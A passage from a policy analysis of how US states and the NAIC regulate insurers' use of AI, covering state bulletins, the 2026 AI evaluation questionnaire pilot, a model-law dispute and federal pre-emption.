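The hypothetical roof model shows what these steps add to the bulletin. Suppose a New York insurer used the model, and it again flagged homes in mostly Black neighborhoods twice as often as others. Staff would then have reason to go on to step 2 and compare roofs of similar age and condition. If the gap disappeared, worse roofs would probably explain the higher rate. If the gap remained because the photographs of those neighborhoods were older, the insurer would not have a fair explanation and should fix the problem, perhaps by buying newer photographs.

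Even if worse roofs did explain the gap, the insurer should still look for an alternative in step 3. It might find that sending an inspector before each non-renewal would remove many of the flags at little cost. The NAIC bulletin does not include such a search.

The department also suggests several statistical measures, including the adverse impact ratio. It expects insurers to test a system before they start using it and regularly afterwards. An insurer that lacks data on a protected characteristic may be able to infer the characteristic by accepted statistical methods, though these will misclassify some people.

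New York does not set a single threshold for an unacceptable disparity, so insurers still have to use judgment. An insurer that chose only the renewal ratio for the roof model, 0.97, might stop at step 1 and never look at the doubled risk of losing coverage.

### California, Texas and the comparison

California's guidance predates the NAIC bulletin. The state issued Bulletin 2022-5 on 30 June 2022 in response to allegations of racial bias and unfair discrimination in marketing, pricing, underwriting and claims. According to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026), the state's insurance department is now surveying insurers on how they use and govern AI, how it affects their operations and what role outside suppliers play. Responses are due on 30 December 2026. A public workshop on 15 December will cover fairness, privacy, human oversight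 and insurers' responsibility for suppliers' technology. The department will use the survey and the workshop to decide whether consumers need further safeguards or insurers need further guidance.

Texas relies on a bulletin of 30 September 2020 about data from outside suppliers. In it, the state reminds insurers that they remain responsible for the accuracy of the data they use, even when another company provides it. The Texas bulletin overlaps with the NAIC's approach to suppliers but does not call for an AI program.

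| Rules | Legal force | Main scope | Testing for unfair discrimination | Regular reporting on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC bulletin | Explains existing law | All licensed insurers, from product design to claims | Encouraged; no set method | No new report; records on request |
| Connecticut | Explains existing law | As in the NAIC bulletin | Expected as part of the program; no set method | Annual certification by domestic insurers |
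| Colorado | Statute and binding regulation | Outside data and related models in life, private auto and health plans | Insurers must document tests and results; no numerical limit | Annual compliance report |
| New York | Explains existing law | Underwriting and pricing | Three-step assessment; no single threshold | No new report; records on request |
| California | Explains existing law | Marketing, pricing, underwriting and claims | No set method | No regular report; survey due 30 December 2026 |
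| Texas | Explains existing law | Data from outside suppliers | No set method | No new report |

Whether a state has adopted the bulletin is a poor measure of how strictly it regulates insurers' use of AI. Colorado and New York do not count as adopters, yet each asks insurers to do more to prevent discrimination than the bulletin does. The bulletin is broader than either state's measures, since it applies to every line of insurance and also covers uses such as fraud detection.

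### Take-up and enforcement

Cole and colleagues reviewed the bulletin's adoption, along with enacted and proposed state laws, and concluded that states are "proactively providing guidelines and specific legislation". That description is fair for the first year, when 21 jurisdictions acted, but less so for the period since, with four adoptions in 2025 and none in early 2026. Some slowing was to be expected, however, because several of the largest states already had their own rules.

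Take-up is also a poor measure of what insurers do. A department can issue the bulletin without knowing whether companies have written programs, or whether those programs catch mistakes. The most useful recommendation from Cole and colleagues would address this gap by adding an AI supplement to the annual statement, the standard financial report that insurers file with regulators. Insurers would disclose each year how they use AI, so regulators could follow changes over time, which they cannot do with the NAIC's one-off surveys.

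A supplement would go further than Connecticut's certification by collecting details of how insurers use AI. It would also add to their paperwork, and some of the details might be trade secrets. Cole and colleagues suggest that regulators concentrate on underwriting, pricing and claims, where there appears to be some consensus that AI matters most. Limiting the supplement to those areas would reduce the burden, but it would leave out the marketing algorithms that worried the Center for Economic Justice.

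It is unclear whether any department has penalized an insurer for a failing that the bulletin helped to expose. The NAIC's map does not track enforcement. Day Pitney wrote in 2024 that it remained to be seen whether Connecticut's bulletin signaled a change in enforcement. The headlines in the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Press Releases* for 2026, up to 12 November, mention no action against an insurer over AI. This is weak evidence because it covers only one state and departments often publish examination reports and settlements separately.

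Enforcement of the bulletin would be hard to trace. A department would charge the insurer under a statute, such as the one on unfair trade practices, and its order might never mention the bulletin, even if examiners had used the bulletin's list of records to build the case. The lawsuits against State Farm and Cigna do not show whether states have enforced the bulletin, because private plaintiffs brought both suits before the NAIC adopted it.

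## The examination questionnaire and the dispute over a model law

In 2025 the NAIC began work on a standard questionnaire for examining how an insurer uses AI and on a possible model law. Both were attempts to go further than the bulletin, and a model law could create duties that a bulletin cannot. The Big Data and AI Working Group, which had run the surveys of insurers, handled both, and its members disagreed about which should come first.

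### The 2025 request for information

On 15 May 2025 the working group asked for comments on a model law by 30 June. In NAIC's *AI Request for Information* (2025), regulators described the bulletin as an important first step, "but not the last step". Eight of the request's ten questions were about a law and two were about the questionnaire.

The central question was whether existing laws would still protect consumers from unfair discrimination and unethical practices as AI changed. Regulators also asked whether a model law should cover every line of insurance, whether small companies should have lighter duties, and whether the same law or a separate one should cover outside suppliers. They also asked for comments on three "pillars" (governance, transparency and accountability) that the chair's staff had presented in March.

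The group received 33 written responses, and speakers from 15 organizations commented at its meeting in Minneapolis on 12 August. Humphreys, who chaired the group that year, played down the significance of the request. He pointed out the next day that he had never said the group would draft a law, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2025).

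None of the seven industry groups that spoke in Minneapolis wanted to start on a model law. The minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025) record their reasons. Klarkowski of NAMIC compared AI to a calculator or a spreadsheet, a tool for activities that the law already governs. Matt Vece of APCIA said that consumers could already complain or sue, and that regulators could impose penalties up to the loss of an insurer's license. Randi Chapman of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association wanted regulators to identify a specific gap in current law before drafting anything. Several groups wanted more states to adopt the bulletin first.

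Patient groups, health care providers and consumer advocates took the other side. Lucy Culp of the Leukemia & Lymphoma Society said about 68% of health insurers were using or planning to use AI to review requests for prior authorization, the insurer approval required before a patient receives a treatment. She wanted a common minimum standard across the states and more consistent testing. The American Hospital Association wanted a qualified clinician to review every recommended denial. Kochenburger proposed a fourth pillar on consumer rights that would let people find out what data an insurer uses about them and correct errors.

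His proposal at least partly answers Chapman's demand to be shown a specific gap. The bulletin gives consumers no procedure for correcting wrong data, and Kochenburger later told the group that the only comparable protection, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of the 1970s, covers a limited part of the data insurers now use.

Humphreys also asked the two health insurance associations whether their members supported human review before any adverse prior authorization decision. Chapman said they did, and that medical professionals already reviewed requests before insurers denied them on clinical grounds. Maine's superintendent, Robert Carey, then asked about denials for other reasons, such as when the policy does not cover the service. Chapman wanted to check before answering.

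Regulators were divided. New Hampshire's department thought it already had enough authority. It proposed comparing how insurers responded to examinations in the states that had issued the bulletin, and legislating only if they exposed gaps. Virginia's department also considered a law premature and wanted the group to spend its limited resources on the questionnaire and staff training. Colorado's department favored continuing to work toward a law, including one that would require quantitative testing of outcomes.

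### The choice in September 2025

The working group returned to the question on 29 September. Humphreys said the main choice was whether to pursue a law then or wait for results from a pilot of the questionnaire. He also raised two narrower possibilities. One was a law on disclosure of what AI and data insurers use and how they use them. The other was a law limited to health insurance, where many states were already considering their own rules. The minutes are in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025).

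Ommen of Iowa thought a law would be premature. He said he did not mean "that legal action isn't needed", only that regulators should first use the questionnaire to learn what insurers were doing (Hilton, 2025, *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*). Conway of Colorado wanted to act before other state and federal bodies did. He called disclosure a logical first step but wanted the group to go further.

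Mary Block of Vermont argued for at least a disclosure law. She said her state already lets its commissioner write disclosure rules, but having a model to refer to would make that easier. Colton Schulz of North Dakota, which was working on its own version of the bulletin, asked for an analysis of what a law could add to it.

Kochenburger objected that anyone could always call work on AI premature "because it's changing so quickly". That objection applies less to New Hampshire's position than to Ommen's, because New Hampshire made moving on conditional on evidence that departments lack the authority they need. But it set no date for deciding whether that condition had been met.

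The meeting ended with a poll of members about what disclosures might look like, but no decision to draft a law. Work on the questionnaire continued, so in practice it came before any law.

### What the questionnaire collects

The working group had published a draft of the questionnaire on 7 July 2025 and received 20 comment letters by early September. The draft had five exhibits, and the 2026 version has four. By August 2026 the NAIC had renamed the questionnaire from AI Systems Evaluation Tool to AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a name that fits its role as an addition to the handbooks examiners already use.

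Regulators can use the questionnaire in market conduct examinations and in financial examinations, which check an insurer's solvency. According to the December 2025 minutes published by the NAIC (2026), Miguel Romero of the NAIC's staff said that the drafters kept a single questionnaire because departments were short of resources, and that regulators might split it later.

The table follows version 5.0, which appears with other meeting papers in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). The last column gives examples from the earlier hypothetical home insurer that uses a model to rate roofs from aerial photographs.

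| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | Where the roof model would appear |
|---|---|---|
| A | Numbers of AI Systems and models in each area of the business, with an inventory of models | Under underwriting, as a model with direct consumer impact |
| B | Its AIS Program, described in a narrative or through a checklist with page references | In the rules on testing and on overseeing vendors |
| C | Details of high-risk models, including purpose, supplier, limitations, testing and any regulatory action over their use | In a full entry, if the insurer rates it high risk |
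| D | Sources and uses of 24 listed types of data, from driving behavior to voice analysis, plus any others the regulator names | Under aerial imagery, with the vendor's name |

An examiner would usually start with Exhibit A and could stop there if the insurer used little AI or used it only for low-risk tasks. All the exhibits are optional, and a department can change or remove questions. The drafters noted that their questions about an AIS Program do not add new requirements for such a program.

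Exhibit C gives examiners a common set of 15 items for each model, which goes beyond the bulletin's list of records. But the insurer still sets the criteria for "high risk", the kind of self-assessment that the Center for Economic Justice had criticized in the bulletin. Version 5.0 limits this discretion somewhat. Insurers must explain how they assess risk, and regulators want the inherent risk, which is the risk before any controls. So the home insurer could not rate its roof model as low risk merely because employees check some of the results.

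The definitions taken from financial examinations are a weakness. Inherent risk means the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting, and materiality is a dollar amount large enough to affect an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. Forty-eight households losing their coverage by mistake would hardly change an examiner's view of a large insurer's finances. Exhibit A has separate columns for models that affect consumers directly, so the roof model should still appear there. Whether it also appeared in Exhibit C might depend on how much weight the insurer gave to the financial definitions.

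Exhibit C also covers results less thoroughly than process. Insurers are to "discuss" their testing for accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination, but they do not have to report a particular measure. The home insurer could describe its check of 100 flagged roofs and leave out the 8 mistakes unless the examiner asked for the figures.

### The 2026 pilot

Trade groups criticized the project heavily before the pilot began. Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that Ommen expected ten insurers to take part. In February 2026 Nathan Houdek of Wisconsin, the working group's new chair, said regulators would keep the scope broad during the pilot to collect as much information as possible and narrow it afterwards, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026).

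The pilot started in March in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Four of these states (California, Colorado, Florida and Louisiana) were not on the NAIC's May list of states that had adopted the bulletin. A department can therefore use the questionnaire without adopting the bulletin, if it has the authority to request the information.

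Some states added the questionnaire to examinations they had already planned, while others sent it separately. State officials met nearly every week to compare experiences, and they surveyed the participating companies. Nicole Crockett of Florida said in August that the collaboration had made the pilot effective.

Most of the published findings concern the form itself. NAIC staff wrote that companies often received several exhibits at once, though they might receive fewer in normal use. The revisions also had to clarify whether a question was about an AI System or a single model within one. The August minutes do not give the number of companies that took part, the number of models they reported or any problems examiners found in those models.

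A presentation at the August meeting gives some indication of what examiners might find. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, said the most consistent answer he heard to questions about governance was that a human was "in the loop". When Ommen asked whether insurers were putting their procedures in writing, Imsirovic replied that he had learned mostly from conversations and had not seen much documentation. AM Best has no formal process for collecting such documents, so this is only an impression, but it suggests that Exhibit B's request for page references could expose gaps in insurers' documentation.

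Imsirovic also argued that a policy was not enough and that a company should be able to give an example of a person challenging or changing an AI result. The questionnaire includes no specific request for such an example, although an examiner could add one.

### Objections and the September revision

On 21 July 2026, ACLI sent the working group detailed objections to version 4.0, the one used in the pilot. It wanted a clear division between questions for market conduct examinations and those for financial ones, explicit confidentiality protections, and permission to give several states the same answers. It also thought the definition of an AI System could cover fixed formulas that cannot change their own behavior.

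The main dispute over scope was whether to include generalized linear models, the traditional pricing formulas. ACLI wanted to exclude them because they are transparent and already subject to oversight. It cited the European Union's insurance authority, which had concluded that the models' risks came mainly from governance and business practices rather than from their structure. But much of the questionnaire concerns governance, so that conclusion is also a reason to include the models.

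Version 5.0 keeps these models in scope and describes them as a form of machine learning that can cause unfair discrimination. Insurers would count them in separate columns from generative AI and from other models. This is a reasonable compromise because it lets examiners set the older models aside and avoids the inconsistent counting that made the NAIC's surveys hard to compare.

ACLI got more of what it wanted on other points. Exhibit A no longer has rows for legal and compliance work or for services to agents. Its catch-all row now covers only areas that could affect consumers directly or have a material financial effect, which is close to the wording ACLI proposed. The new definition of direct consumer impact largely excludes back-office tools. Regulators may also, but need not, accept answers that an insurer has already given another state if those answers are still current.

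The text provides confidentiality only as far as the requesting state's law does, and it instructs regulators to cite the relevant statutes. An insurer may therefore be less certain of confidentiality when a department sends the questionnaire outside a formal examination. ACLI had also asked the group to drop Exhibit D, or at least limit it to high-risk systems, but the group kept the exhibit and simplified it. The group also added questions, including one on how insurers make AI decisions explainable and another on how they monitor and test vendors' systems.

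The working group planned to take comments on version 5.0 for 30 days in September and on version 6.0 for 14 days in October. It would then consider version 7.0 for adoption at the fall national meeting. That meeting was scheduled for 14–17 November 2026 in Dallas, according to *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026). It is unclear whether members adopted the questionnaire there.

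Another NAIC group was drafting a framework for outside suppliers, the subject of one question in the 2025 request, and was aiming for the same meeting. Carlton Fields' *Around the Track NAIC's Technology Regulation Work So Far in 2026* (2026) describes the draft, which covers property and casualty pricing and underwriting. The draft encourages suppliers to join a registry shared by the states, certify each year that their governance works and complies with the law, and report major changes to their models. Insurers would remain fully responsible for their own compliance. Some commenters objected that suppliers would have to certify compliance they could not control, according to the August minutes in NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026).

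### Conway's case for a law

In an August 2026 interview with Ross (2026), published in *NAIC summer 2026*, Conway again called for a model law. He argued that if insurance commissioners did not regulate insurers' AI, "somebody else will fill that void" and would do it badly, and he gave an example from his own state.

Colorado passed a general AI law in 2024, separate from its 2021 insurance statute. Businesses using high-risk AI to make important decisions about consumers would have had to notify those consumers beforehand and explain the decisions afterwards. The law was due to take effect in February 2026 but drew criticism from industry, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains. Governor Jared Polis later signed a replacement, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

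The 2026 law gives the state's attorney general broad authority over AI but exempts insurers, because the insurance commissioner already regulated their use of it under the 2021 statute. Conway said insurers resisted that statute at first but were later "exceptionally happy" to have it, because it spared them a second regulator.

The example supports a law better than it supports another bulletin. Colorado had a statute and binding rules, and Conway's account doesn't show that legislators would exempt insurers in a state with only a bulletin. Still, this is a single case, described by the official whose authority the exemption preserved. A model law would also have to pass each state's legislature, which could still give the attorney general a role.

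Conway also claimed broad agreement among regulators on the need to act, and pointed out that half the states had adopted the bulletin. Adoption is weak evidence of support for a law, because New Hampshire, Virginia and Iowa had all adopted the bulletin by the time their officials advised waiting in 2025.

In 2025, the industry argued that existing law is sufficient and that regulators have not identified a gap. That argument is about whether consumers need more protection, while Conway's is about who will provide it. Insurers could be right that current law protects consumers and still be subject to rules written by someone else.

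### The legislators' model act

A committee of the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organization of state lawmakers, had already introduced a rival proposal in July 2025, a draft model act on AI in claims. Its sponsors, New York Assembly member Erik Dilan and Oklahoma state representative Forrest Bennett, based it on two Florida bills that had failed that year.

The draft covers all lines of insurance. Only a qualified person with authority over the claim could deny all or part of it. That person would first have to analyze the facts and the policy, check the AI's output for accuracy and review earlier human decisions on the claim. The insurer would keep records of the review, and the denial notice would have to include a contact for more information and a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the decision.

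The NCOIL draft is much stricter on claims than the NAIC bulletin, which treats human involvement as one of several factors in deciding how strict controls should be. The draft is also far narrower. For example, it would not apply to the roof model, because a non-renewal is not a claim.

ACLI, NAMIC, APCIA and AHIP opposed the draft in a joint letter. They argued that insurers' uses of AI vary too much across lines of business for a single approach, and that NCOIL should first establish whether existing laws left any risks uncovered. The American Medical Association supported the draft, citing insurers' use of AI to deny health coverage with little or no human oversight.

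Human review could also make claims decisions less accurate. At the H Committee's August 2026 meeting, its chair, Michael Yaworsky of Florida, described a scenario in which a nearly fully automated process handled health claims more accurately than the insurer's usual process. Most people he had discussed it with still preferred substantial human involvement, even with poorer results. The NCOIL draft would limit this risk by requiring a person only for denials and reductions, so an insurer could still approve claims automatically.

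NCOIL planned to resume discussion of the draft at its annual meeting in November 2025. Like an NAIC model law, the draft would bind insurers only in states that enacted it. It still lends some support to Conway's warning, because lawmakers were drafting their own rules while the commissioners were debating whether to begin.

### Federal pre-emption

Conway's warning also covered the federal government, where the main proposals would stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress considered putting a moratorium on state AI rules in H.R.1. Humphreys said state insurance regulators had been a strong voice in persuading Congress to remove it. That December President Trump warned states against regulating AI. Levy (2026) reports in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that six months later states were increasingly doing so anyway, while Congress had stalled.

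A moratorium's effect on insurance would depend on its wording. States could cite the McCarran-Ferguson Act to argue that a general moratorium on AI rules does not cover insurance, though they might have to defend that position in court. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming insurance in the moratorium.

The NAIC does not treat the Act as sufficient protection. Its March 2026 brief, *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*, opposes federal pre-emption and warns that a moratorium would override effective state regulation and make it harder to enforce laws on unfair discrimination and consumer protection.

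If a ban did reach insurance, rules written specifically for AI would probably be the most likely to be blocked, including Colorado's insurance regulation and any statute based on an NAIC model law. A ban limited to such rules might leave general laws on unfair trade practices and claims in force. Departments could still penalize an insurer for an unlawful decision made with AI, but they might be unable to require the testing and records that would help them detect it.
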